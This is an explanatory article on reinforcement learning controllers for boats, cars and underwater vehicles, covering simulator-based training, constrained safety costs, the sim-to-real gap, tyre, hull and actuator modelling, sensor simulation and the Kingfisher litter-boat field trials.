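# Reinforcement learning on real vehicles and vessels: simulator limits and the safety of physical training

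## What it means for a vehicle to learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for each result. Engineers use it to produce controllers for cars, boats, underwater vehicles and aircraft, often because the forces on the vehicle, such as water drag on a hull, are hard to model well enough for a conventional controller.

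A vehicle of this kind is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software controls physical processes through sensors and actuators. Actuators are devices that turn commands into force or movement, such as thrusters, brakes and steering motors. An agent controlling a vehicle can send a heavy object somewhere it shouldn't go by trying a bad action, while an agent playing a board game risks only losing the game. Most of the methods and rules in this field follow from that difference.

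### The learning loop

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a controller for a small boat with two thrusters that has to steer over a piece of floating litter and catch it in a net. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics card, and the design has all the parts of the trial-and-error loop in a simple form.

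At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a list of eight numbers. Two are the thruster commands from the previous step. Three are the boat's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. One is the distance to the target, and the last two are the cosine and sine of the target's bearing, because a plain angle would jump from 180 to −180 degrees as the target passed behind the boat.

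The policy is the rule that maps this observation to an action. Here it is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one command for each thruster. The boat then moves, and a new observation arrives with the reward.

The engineers use the reward to specify what they want the boat to do. The boat earns one point for every metre it gains on the target, further points for turning its bow towards it, and ten points for coming within ten centimetres of it. It loses a little for thruster effort and for leaving a set range of speeds, and 0.05 points for every step. A step that brings the boat five centimetres closer therefore only offsets the step penalty, if nothing else changes. The learning algorithm works out how to steer by adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

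For that to work, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible commands, and the agent draws one at random. At the start of training on the litter boat, that distribution had a standard deviation of 1.0 on a command scale only two units wide, so the early commands were close to random. This does no harm in simulation, but on the water the thrusters would surge back and forth with no purpose.

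The reward has no term for swimmers, rocks or other boats. Batista and colleagues also kept the training water free of obstacles to concentrate on the capture task, so nothing in the training discourages collisions.

### Markov decision processes and cost limits

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the vehicle can be in;
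- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The litter boat uses a γ of 0.99, so a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward today. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Observations from real vehicles don't fully meet this assumption, because sensors never report the full state. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of wear on motors and joints, which changes how a machine responds but which sensors don't usually measure.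 The partially observable Markov decision process is a more general model that accounts for such hidden state, but many engineers, like Batista and colleagues, treat the observation as if it were the state.

How should safety enter? One way is to subtract points for dangerous events, as the boat's reward does for wasted effort. The trouble is that the agent can then trade safety against speed at whatever rate the weights happen to imply. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward, each step produces a cost, for example 1 if the vehicle touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and the problem becomes:

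maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

where J_r is expected reward, J_c is expected cost and b is the cost limit, the largest expected amount of unsafe behaviour that a policy may have and still count as safe. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use exactly this definition: a policy is safe if its expected cost in the real environment is at or below the limit, and unsafe otherwise.

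This guarantee is weaker than the word "safe" suggests. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that it is only statistical. It keeps the average cost over many episodes within a limit but does not rule out individual violations. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from start to finish or failure. Suppose the cost is 1 per collision and the limit is 0.01 per episode. A policy that hits something once in every hundred trips satisfies the constraint, as does one that makes 999 clean trips and then hits ten things on the thousandth.

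The cost function also leaves out severity unless someone builds it in. Without it, scraping a buoy and striking a swimmer both count as 1. Someone has to choose the costs and the limit, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the operators of many real systems have never written down their safety constraints.

The constraint also does not necessarily apply while the agent is still learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues separate methods that aim to avoid violations during training from methods that break the constraints in training and only deliver a finished policy that respects them. The second kind is acceptable in a simulator, but on a vehicle the violations can be real accidents.

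### Why training normally starts in a simulator

Tangri and Calliess give two reasons for training in simulation. The first is safety, because an exploring agent has to visit some harmful states to learn which states are harmful. The second is that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to gather than real experience.

Training in simulation is fast mostly because many copies of the vehicle run at once. A modern graphics card can simulate thousands of vehicles in parallel, each with its own starting position and all under the same policy. Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025), in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, ran 4,096 copies of an underwater vehicle on one consumer card and report training times under two minutes. Their experiments lasted 100 episodes of 512 steps, or about 210 million steps across all copies. A single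 real vehicle making ten decisions a second would need about eight months of continuous running to collect as many.

Fast parallel simulation is fairly new for marine vehicles. *MarineGym* (2025) describes a simulator that runs over 8,000 underwater environments on one graphics card and reaches 250,000 frames a second. According to the paper, an earlier effort to speed up an existing underwater simulator managed 32 environments and about 1,000 frames a second.

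Some driving simulators have reached similar speeds by representing traffic as plain objects such as vehicles and lanes. Researchers turned to them because photorealistic simulators, which render what a car's cameras would record, are too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains. The simulator in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) runs at 390,000 steps a second on one graphics card. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so it simulates almost eleven hours of driving every second. The drawback is that the policy trains on clean lists of objects, which a real car has to extract from its sensor data.

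Parallel copies suit on-policy methods, a common family of learning algorithms that can only use data from the current version of the policy. Every copy runs for a short stretch, then the algorithm pools the results, updates the network and repeats the cycle with fresh data. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that a cost limit usually applies to a whole episode, while the short stretches often end before any copy has finished one. The algorithm can then make an update without a single complete episode from which to measure cost. Their remedy builds on starting the copies at different points in the episode, so that each batch covers all of it.

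A simulator also makes it easy to start again after a crash, because the program puts the vehicle back at its starting point and begins the next episode. Someone has to fetch a real vehicle, unless it can return on its own. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, found that most kinds of robot task still lacked automatic resets and safe ways to explore, so people had to reset the robots and keep exploration safe.

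Trial and error is also harder on a real machine. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues stress that often only one copy of the system exists and that its exploratory actions "do not come for free". Trials cannot be sped up, and almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings. Conventional training also relies on crashes to signal that an action was bad. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, call this the inherent difficulty of training on a physical robot, because crashes are expensive and endanger people nearby.

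### The sim-to-real gap and zero-shot transfer

The catch is that no simulator matches the world exactly. Writers have called the mismatch the "reality gap" since at least the 1990s (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points to a paper of 1995), but the term can cover two different things. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments, such as wrong friction or a missing sensor delay. They use "performance gap" for the difference in how well one policy does in each:

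G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The sim-to-real gap here means the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how the same policy behaves on the real vehicle. Engineers can measure it with whatever quantity matters to them. Batista and colleagues run matched trials in simulation and on the water, take the absolute difference in a measure such as final distance to the target, and average it over the trials.

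The distinction matters because one gap can be large while the other is small. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a perfect copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer well. Conversely, a small simulator error can cause poor transfer if it affects something the policy relies on heavily. A small gap in reward is also no evidence of safety if the reward has no term for safety. For example, a boat could reach its target in the same time in simulation and in reality, yet pass much closer to a swimmer in one than in the other. Tangri and Calliess make the general point that a policy can meet its cost limit in simulation and break it in reality.

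Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on the real vehicle with no further training. The transfer still counts as zero-shot even if engineers took many measurements from the vehicle to build the simulator, as Batista and colleagues did with their boat's thrusters.

### Three routes to a trained vehicle

The most common approach is to train a policy entirely in simulation and then run it on the vehicle without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. All the exploration therefore happens in software. Tang and colleagues graded published work on six levels, from simulation-only results to commercial products, and found that the more mature results had often come from this approach, especially in walking and navigation, where the physics is comparatively easy to simulate.

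A second possibility is to train the agent in simulation and then continue training on the vehicle. The agent already behaves reasonably when it starts on the vehicle, so it should need far fewer real trials and make fewer erratic moves. It still explores, though, and any update can make the policy worse.

The remaining option is to train on the vehicle from the start, with a randomly initialised network. This avoids the sim-to-real gap in the policy because the policy never learns from a simulator's errors. But the agent then makes its worst early mistakes on the real machine, so something or someone has to step in when it chooses badly. Evans and colleagues used a software supervisor on a one-tenth-scale racing car, while early learning on a real car relied on a safety driver, a person aboard who can disengage the policy and take control. Tang and colleagues' survey of the field found far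 fewer successful examples of real-world learning than of zero-shot transfer.

### Training, evaluation and operation

A report that a boat or car "used reinforcement learning in the real world" can describe any of three activities, which put people at risk in different ways.

During training, exploration adds deliberate randomness to the policy's actions, and each update changes the policy slightly, so results from a morning test may not hold for the policy running that afternoon. Unlike training in a simulator, training on a real vehicle puts the crew at risk, along with anyone close enough to be hit.

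During evaluation, engineers freeze the policy and measure how it performs. The litter boat's field trials were evaluations, so the boat did not learn from running on real water. The main hazard in such trials is that the size of the sim-to-real gap is unknown when the policy first runs outside the simulator. A policy trained on the vehicle itself can pose a different hazard. Evans and colleagues removed their supervisor after training to test whether the car could drive without it, so the car first ran unprotected during evaluation.

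In operation, the finished policy runs for much longer and among people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Rare failures matter most at this stage. If a policy causes an average of one collision per 10,000 hours, a 100-hour evaluation has about a 1% chance of producing one, while a fleet of 100 vehicles each working ten hours a day would have a collision every ten days on average.

A vehicle that keeps learning after it enters service is in training and in operation at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that an agent on a real system must act safely throughout learning. They recommend counting violations of each safety constraint separately, both during and after training.

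## Where simulated motion departs from real motion

A simulator moves a vehicle in small time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on the vehicle, works out the acceleration, and updates the speed and position. Most of the error comes from the formulas for the forces, because the forces from tyres, water and air depend on quantities engineers can't easily measure. The rest comes largely from the actuators, which seldom deliver exactly the force the policy commands when it commands it.

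A policy can correct many of these errors because it receives a new observation at every step. If the wind pushes a boat further than it did in simulation, the next observation includes the extra drift, and the policy steers to correct it. Errors in how the vehicle responds to commands are harder to correct, because the correction is itself a command and its effect also differs from the one in simulation.

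### Tyres

A tyre pushes a car forwards, backwards or sideways only when it slips a little against the road. For braking and accelerating, *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) defines the slip ratio as

κ = (ωR − U) / U

where ω is the wheel's rate of rotation, R its radius and U the speed of the car. A freely rolling wheel has a slip ratio of 0 and a locked wheel has −1. The force on the tyre is the friction coefficient μ multiplied by the vertical load on the wheel, and μ depends on slip through an equation called the Magic Formula:

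μ = D sin[ C arctan( Bκ − E(Bκ − arctan Bκ) ) ]

The Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka developed this family of equations. They are called "magic" because their form isn't derived from physical theory, yet they fit measurements from a wide variety of tyres. B sets how steeply friction rises with slip, D sets its peak, and C and E adjust the shape of the curve. With different values, the same equation can describe friction on dry, wet and snowy roads.

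As a tyre's slip increases, its braking or driving force rises almost in a straight line, reaches a peak and then falls. Sideways force follows a similar curve but depends on the slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. An ordinary car tyre produces its greatest sideways force at a slip angle of roughly 6 to 10 degrees.

The amount of slip at which tire friction peaks matters a great deal for control. When a car brakes, the brake slows the wheel while friction with the road keeps it turning. Below the peak, more slip increases friction until the two balance. Past the peak, more slip reduces friction, so the brake overcomes it and the wheel locks. A simulator with the peak in the wrong place therefore gets the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. Harder braking or sharper steering can add grip in simulation but reduce it on the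 road, for instance when the real surface is more slippery than the simulated one.

The curve also changes while the car is moving, because braking and turning shift load between the wheels, and a tyre's maximum friction force grows less than proportionally with load. In one set of tyre measurements, doubling the load from 900 to 1,800 pounds lowered the peak sideways coefficient of friction from 1.10 to 0.97, so the maximum sideways force rose by only 76%.

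The calculations in *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010) give higher friction when the contact pressure between rubber and road is lower. A car tyre's stiffness also depends on its inflation pressure, usually rising at first as the tyre is inflated and then falling at high pressures, but the paper's tyre model does not include this effect.

Temperature is harder still to simulate, because it depends on how the tyre has been used. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) describes a model from Renault and Chalmers University of Technology that predicts the tyre's surface temperature from slip angle, wheel tilt, speed, inflation pressure, load and the temperature a moment earlier, then uses the prediction to rescale the coefficients of the Magic Formula. The engineers fitted the model on a test rig and had to add the air temperature around the wheel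 and the cooling effect of airflow before they could validate it on a track. Two identical cars at the same place and speed can have different grip because one has just been driven harder, and a policy that observes only position and speed cannot tell them apart.

Tyre forces also take time to build up. A tyre's relaxation length, the distance it rolls before its sideways force reaches 63% of the final value, is typically 0.12 to 0.45 metres, which means a lag of 12 to 45 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. In *Modeling of the Influence of Operational Parameters on Tire Lateral Dynamics*, Alcázar Vargas, Pérez Fernández and colleagues (2022) measured these effects on a test bench and built a simple model that calculates relaxation length from load and speed, and friction from tread temperature. They also found that some of the variables they tested hardly mattered, so a useful tyre model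 can leave those out.

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to model all of these effects accurately, and they left out tyre forces. They trained on a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, each rolling exactly where it points. On a closed, paved course of 1.9 kilometres, at up to about 40 km/h, their real car deviated from the intended path by 2.9 centimetres on average and 18.5 centimetres at most.

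But the learned policy drove a virtual car, and a conventional feedback controller steered the real one along the virtual car's path. The result is good evidence that such a controller can compensate for the mismatch in ordinary driving, but it gives little indication of how the real car would behave if the policy steered it directly. Steinecker and colleagues also warn that the bicycle model is insufficient for drifting, where the tyres slide sideways at large angles.

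Tyre errors show up most clearly in drifting. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, note that drifting policies which perform well in simulation often fail on physical cars. The simulator in *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) included motor and tyre dynamics, but it modelled drifting inaccurately, and the real race car overshot its goal. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), which studies one-tenth-scale F1TENTH cars, faults other simulators for lacking tyre characteristics and actuator dynamics.

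### Hulls and moving water

Marine simulators usually start from an equation of motion associated with the Norwegian engineer Thor Fossen. In one common form it reads:

(M_RB + M_A)ν̇ + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν + g(η) = τ_thrust + τ_wind + τ_wave + τ_current

Here ν is a list of six velocities (forwards, sideways, vertical, and the rates of roll, pitch and yaw), ν̇ is their rate of change, and η is the position and orientation of the vessel. The other terms are:

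- M_RB, the vessel's own mass and rotational inertia, and M_A, the added mass, which accounts for the water that has to accelerate along with the hull;
- C(ν), the Coriolis and centripetal terms, which arise because the equation describes motion from the viewpoint of a turning vessel;
- D(ν), the damping, mostly drag, with one part that grows in proportion to speed and another that grows with its square;
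- g(η), gravity and buoyancy;
- the τ terms, the forces and torques from thrusters, wind, waves and currents.

Many textbooks handle currents differently, by calculating the water forces from the vessel's velocity relative to the water.

The mass of a small boat is easy to measure with a scale. Added mass is harder to estimate because it has an effect only while the vessel accelerates, and slow acceleration may come from a large added mass or from slow thrusters. Damping differs in every direction and is hardest to estimate in turns. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues, 2025) lists the coefficients for the Kingfisher, the litter-catching boat described earlier. Both sideways coefficients are exactly 99.99, which suggests that the fitting routine reached an upper bound.

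They considered the linear coefficient for turning so uncertain that they varied it by up to 100% in either direction during training, compared with 10% for the other coefficients. At a turning rate of 0.3 radians per second, the published values give a resisting torque of 3.3 newton metres, but with this variation it can be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.1. They left out the Coriolis terms, which they judged negligible because the boat moves at less than 1.5 metres per second, though a model of a faster vessel would need to include them.

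Wind and current change from minute to minute, so engineers can only measure the conditions on a given day. Before the later field trials, Batista and colleagues let the Kingfisher boat drift unpowered for over seven minutes and recorded forward speeds of up to 0.29 metres per second, compared with its normal speed of about 0.5 metres per second.

A learned policy can still work despite errors in the water forces. In the 2025 simulations, Batista and colleagues moved the boat's centre of mass up to 12.5 centimetres to one side and tried 399 combinations of goal and starting speed at each setting. The policy, which had trained with a varying centre of mass, kept a success rate near 100%. The success rate fell sharply for a model predictive controller, which plans each move by running an equation of the boat forwards in time. Its equation included only the linear part of the damping, so the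 comparison shows how sensitive this particular controller was to a wrong model, and one with a better model might have coped.

### Wings and control surfaces

A wing's force curve is much like a tyre's. Lift grows almost in proportion to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, typically up to around 15 degrees. Beyond that, the air separates from the wing's upper surface, so lift drops and drag rises sharply. The separated flow is unsteady and may reattach only at a smaller angle than the one at which it separated, so lift depends on the wing's recent motion as well as its current angle. Simulators fast enough for reinforcement learning usually take lift and drag from a table or a short formula, which works well in ordinary flight but badly once the flow separates.

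Most fixed-wing aircraft steer with hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. The force from a given deflection grows with the square of airspeed, so halving the speed cuts the force to a quarter. A surface in separated flow may have almost no effect. Servos also turn at a limited speed, linkages have some play, and air pressure can stop a weak servo short of the commanded angle. A simulator that moves the surface instantly to the angle the policy commands leaves out these mechanical limits.

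### From command to force

A command passes through a control board and a motor before it becomes a force, and each adds delay. The usual way to model a sluggish motor is a first-order lag. Chang (2025), in *Learning to Dock*, an Oregon State University thesis on underwater docking, uses one for thrusters. With the sign of the exponent written in the usual way, the propeller speed after a time step Δt is

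ω_new = e^(−Δt/τ) ω_old + (1 − e^(−Δt/τ)) ω_command

The time constant τ (distinct from the forces above) is the time a propeller takes to complete 63% of a change in speed. Engineers would normally find τ by recording how the propeller responds to commands. The BlueROV2, a popular underwater research vehicle, has no speed sensors on its thrusters, so Chang had to assume a value. Debris can also slow a thruster in service, which would make even a measured value outdated.

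A rate limiter causes a different kind of delay by capping how fast a command may change. Small adjustments pass almost at once, while large ones take much longer. Car designers can build this limit into the policy's actions if they know about it. Steinecker and colleagues' policy commands a steering rate of at most 0.5 radians per second, because commanding the steering angle directly could produce jumps that no steering motor can follow.

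On the Kingfisher, the firmware of a proprietary microcontroller contained a rate limiter, which restricted how quickly the thruster command could change. Batista and colleagues had measured the thrusters by holding the boat still and recording its pull at a series of fixed commands. That test gives an accurate curve of force against command, but it cannot detect a rate limiter, which acts only when the command changes. They also could not easily have found the limiter from the boat's movements, since slow thrusters and a heavy hull produce much the same motion. They found it by measuring the electrical signal between the microcontroller and the motor controllers while they varied the input.

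Changing from full reverse to full forward took up to about two seconds. In that time the boat can travel a metre, but the task requires it to pass within 15 centimetres of the target.

### The Kingfisher trials

Batista and colleagues then measured how much this limiter mattered compared with other errors. They trained the policy in one simulator and tested it both on the water and in Gazebo, a second simulator with independently written physics and a copy of the rate limiter. In both tests, a program supplied the targets through a model of the boat's camera, so that variations in what a real camera detects could not affect the comparison.

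There were 15 targets, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and five bearings, and the team repeated them under 14 conditions. That made 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. The six metrics were:

- time taken per metre of initial distance;
- thruster effort per metre, which they call energy;
- excess rotation, the amount of turning beyond what the boat needed to face the target;
- final distance from the target;
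- path deviation, the extra distance travelled compared with a straight line;
- success, meaning a first pass within 15 centimetres.

All but two conditions used a policy trained with the rate limiter. The other two used one trained the same way but without the limiter. Each cell in the table below gives the simulated result, then the field result.

| Condition | Success (%) | Energy per metre | Excess rotation (rad) |
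|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 100 / 100 | 32.5 / 32.9 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Position estimate 100 ms late | 100 / 100 | 31.3 / 32.9 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| Policy trained without rate limiter | 93 / 73 | 58.5 / 64.4 | 2.22 / 2.15 |
| Trained without rate limiter, estimate 100 ms late | 67 / 60 | 60.4 / 64.0 | 2.31 / 2.06 |
| Right thruster 10% weaker | 100 / 100 | 34.6 / 34.8 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Right thruster 30% weaker | 100 / 100 | 40.6 / 40.2 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
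| Right thruster 50% weaker | 100 / 93 | 52.2 / 53.1 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| 5.2 kg load, 10 cm off centre | 100 / 100 | 35.6 / 41.0 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| 5.2 kg load, 20 cm off centre | 100 / 100 | 39.1 / 42.1 | 0.34 / 0.25 |
| Target noise, 5 pixels | 100 / 100 | 32.8 / 34.0 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Target noise, 25 pixels | 100 / 100 | 32.7 / 35.1 | 0.38 / 0.29 |
| Target noise, 50 pixels | 100 / 100 | 32.5 / 33.6 | 0.50 / 0.36 |
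| Moderate combination | 100 / 100 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Strong combination | 100 / 100 | 57.1 / 54.9 | 1.04 / 0.63 |

The moderate combination uses the 10% weaker thruster, the 10 cm load and 5 pixels of noise. The strong combination uses the 30% weaker thruster, the 20 cm load and 50 pixels of noise.

The policy trained without the limiter performed worst. It succeeded in 93% of simulated trials and 73% of field trials, used nearly twice the normal energy, and swung from side to side on its way to the target. The likely cause is a delay in the thrusters' response that was absent in training. When the policy reverses the thrusters to stop a turn, they keep pushing the boat round for a while, so it turns too far, and the policy's next correction also takes effect late.

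When the position estimate was also 100 milliseconds late, success fell to 67% in simulation and 60% in the field. The same delay did not harm the policy trained with the limiter. At half a metre per second, a 100-millisecond delay causes a position error of only five centimetres, which matters little unless the boat is already oscillating.

Noise in the target position barely mattered either. With 50 pixels of noise, five times the error of about 10 pixels that the team saw in real detections, every trial succeeded and the boat passed within four centimetres of the target on average. One reason is that an error of a few pixels shifts the estimated position of a distant target by a lot and a nearby one by very little, so the error shrinks as the boat approaches. The noise was also drawn anew for each camera frame, twice a second, so successive errors tended to cancel out. A constant bias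 in the camera might have affected the boat more than random noise of the same size.

Heavier loads and weaker thrusters mostly made the boat use more energy. The only other miss was in a field test with the right thruster at half strength, when the boat could not turn sharply enough, but it reached the target on a later pass. Batista and colleagues conclude that simulators for this task should prioritize modeling the actuators accurately, then the water forces, and that more realistic detection noise would add little. They caution against applying the same priorities to other tasks.

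With 15 trials per condition, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 93% and 73% success rates represent 14 and 11 successes, and that difference is too small to establish that the policy does worse in the field than in simulation. The rise in excess rotation is much more convincing because it was about tenfold in both places.

### Small gaps and bad policies

Written as a formula, the gap that Batista and colleagues report is:

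G(π) = (1/n) Σ | Ψ_sim,i(π) − Ψ_real,i(π) |

where Ψ is any of the six metrics and i runs over the n pairs of trials. For excess rotation, the policy trained without the limiter has a gap of 0.07 radians. The properly trained policy under 50 pixels of noise has a gap of 0.14, twice as large, and it never missed a target. Anyone who chose between the two by their gaps would pick the one that failed more than a quarter of its field trials.

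The gap measures how well the test simulator matches reality for a given policy. Gazebo included the rate limiter, so the bad policy swung about there just as it did on the water. A small gap means that the engineers can trust the simulated result, and here that result was poor. If the team had never found the limiter, Gazebo would have lacked it too, and the policy would probably have looked fine until it reached the water.

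Some of the published gaps are also smaller than the formula would give. They match the difference between the simulation and field averages for each condition, so differences in opposite directions on individual trials cancel out. The formula averages the size of the difference on each trial, which prevents this. For example, the policy trained without the limiter and tested with the late position estimate missed five targets in simulation and six in the field, so its published gap in success is 0.07. If those were eleven different targets, the formula would give 0.73, because the simulated and field results would differ on most trials even though the overall success rates were nearly equal.

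### Ranking the errors in underwater docking

Chang tried to rank the sources of the sim-to-real gap for a BlueROV2 with eight thrusters that has to enter a dock, a hollow cube 70 centimetres wide. Chang ran no trials in water. Training took place in a simulator without disturbances, and altered versions of that simulator, each with one change, stood in for the real world.

The vehicle missed by about 40 centimetres, more than half the width of the dock, when it carried a 5 kg payload 30 centimetres from its centre, when its centre of buoyancy shifted by 15 centimetres, or when it lost one thruster at random. The payload also tilted or turned the vehicle by about 0.6 radians, and the buoyancy shift did so by about 0.5. Waves, currents and tripling the thruster time constant from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds had very little effect.

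Torque explains much of this ranking. A 5 kg weight at 30 centimetres exerts a torque of about 15 newton metres on the vehicle, while the simulated waves and currents pushed it without turning it. Chang points this out and also notes that the dock stayed still in the waves. Real waves would rock both the vehicle and the dock, so the thesis is weak evidence that waves are harmless.

A difference in the length of the delays may explain why the finding on thruster lag seems to contradict the Kingfisher trials. A thruster with a time constant of 0.15 seconds completes 95% of a change in under half a second, while a full reversal on the Kingfisher takes up to two seconds. Chang also suspected that the longer lag contributed to oscillations when combined with the other disturbances, much as the late position estimate on the Kingfisher did harm only in combination with other factors.

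*Learning to Dock* (Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper with the same main title as the thesis, reached a different result on payloads. A policy trained with no payload remained highly effective in tests with up to 7 kg at 30 centimetres, a load that twists the vehicle harder than the one in the thesis. Training with varied payloads improved performance only marginally. The paper's thrusters responded instantly while those in the thesis lagged, and the reward weights also differed, but neither study tested whether such differences explain the disagreement.

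It is therefore uncertain where payloads rank, even within one research group and one family of simulators. Such a study also can't rank an error that nobody thought to put into the simulator. The Kingfisher's rate limiter was one such error until the team measured the signal to the motors.

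## Where simulated sensors, traffic and onboard networks depart from real ones

The Kingfisher boat coped well with noise in its target's position, but the program always supplied a target in roughly the right place. A real camera can miss litter altogether or report litter where there is only a patch of sunlight, and random noise around the correct position doesn't represent either error. A policy that steers by cameras, lidar, radar or sonar therefore depends on how closely the simulator imitates those sensors and on how it moves the cars and ships they detect.

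### How a simulator produces sensor data

Most simulated cameras rely on a video-game engine, which calculates the colour of each pixel from a 3D model of the scene and its lights. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, runs on the Unreal game engine, and the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that its images still look different from real camera footage. Game engines are poor at reproducing some of the effects that cause the most trouble on the road, such as a low sun that washes out part of the image or raindrops on the lens. On calm water, a bridge pier can cast a reflection that ripples break into moving patches resembling floating objects.

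Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Simulators usually cast a straight ray for each pulse and return the distance to the first surface it meets. A real pulse may bounce back from a raindrop, which puts a point in empty air, or glance off glass or still water and never return. A spinning lidar also takes about a tenth of a second to complete a turn. A car at 20 metres per second travels two metres in that time, which distorts the scan. A simulator that captures the whole scan in one instant omits this distortion.

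Simulators can imitate radar with little computation by starting from simulated lidar. Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026) did this for inland shipping in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*. Their simulator sends out rays in all directions to a range of five kilometres and draws each point they hit as an ellipse on a radar image. Because a radar beam spreads, the ellipse widens with distance. Its half-width is r tan(α/2), where r is the range and α is the angular width of the beam. A two-degree beam is about 35 metres across at one kilometre, so two barges side by side can merge into a single echo, as they can on a real display.

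The method reproduces the geometry of radar, but it treats every surface as an ideal reflector, so a fibreglass dinghy returns as strong an echo as a steel hull. Lesy and colleagues list other effects that it omits:

- sea clutter, the echoes from waves;
- multipath echoes, which bounce off a second surface such as a quay wall, arrive late and appear as a ghost vessel beyond the real one;
- sidelobe returns, which come from weak beams to either side of the main one and show an object in the wrong direction.

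Training on such clean images does not teach a policy to distinguish real echoes from false ones. Lesy and colleagues reasonably argue that sea clutter matters less on sheltered waterways, but ports are full of walls and steel hulls, which cause false echoes through multipath reflection. They leave a comparison with real radar recordings to future work.

Sonar also produces ghosts, because sound bounces off both the surface and the seabed. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so an echo from an object 75 metres away takes a tenth of a second to return. Layers of water at different temperatures bend its path. A simulator that traces sound in straight lines at a fixed speed shows distant objects in slightly wrong places and leaves out the ghosts.

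Calibration drift can affect any of these sensors. Engineers measure a sensor's position and angle when they fit it, but vibration or a knock can later move it. For a camera two metres above the road, one degree of unnoticed tilt shifts the estimated position of a point ten metres ahead by about a metre. A simulated camera keeps its programmed position and angle unless someone deliberately changes them.

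### Why a realistic image can still mislead a policy

People judge an image by the objects they recognise in it, but a neural network can use any pattern that helps it earn reward, including edge sharpness, image grain and other details that people overlook. If every car in a simulator had a crisp dark shadow underneath, the images would look right to people, but a network could learn to find cars by their shadows and then miss them on an overcast day.

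Measurements from NVIDIA show that how realistic a generated video looks does not always match how useful it is. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system that generates driving video, and its engineers scored several versions of it in two ways. They used the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real video and is lower when the two match more closely. They also ran an existing vehicle detector on the generated video and measured how accurately it found the cars.

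Choosing between two versions of the model by video distance, where lower is better, would have favored the one in which the detector worked far less well. An intermediate version had a video distance of 31.7 and a detection score of 0.221, while the finished model with a faster but cruder image decoder had a video distance of 45.4 and a detection score of 0.376.

### Giving the policy a simpler picture

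One response is to have a segmentation network label each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and to give the policy only the labels. Paintwork, shadows and lighting then affect the policy only if they cause the network to mislabel pixels.

Lesy and colleagues took a segmentation network trained only on real photographs and tested it on images from their simulated waterway. Its labels overlapped with the correct ones by 99% for water and 94% for obstacles (shared area divided by combined area). This is encouraging, but buoys cover so few pixels that the network could miss every one without lowering these scores much.

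*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used segmentation to move a driving policy, DriveVLM-RL, from the CARLA simulator to a full-size Ford E-Transit electric van. The policy had trained on a perfect bird's-eye map from CARLA, which no real vehicle has. Part of its training reward came from a vision-language model's assessment of how dangerous the scene looked, but the finished policy runs without that model. Four modules connect the policy to the van.

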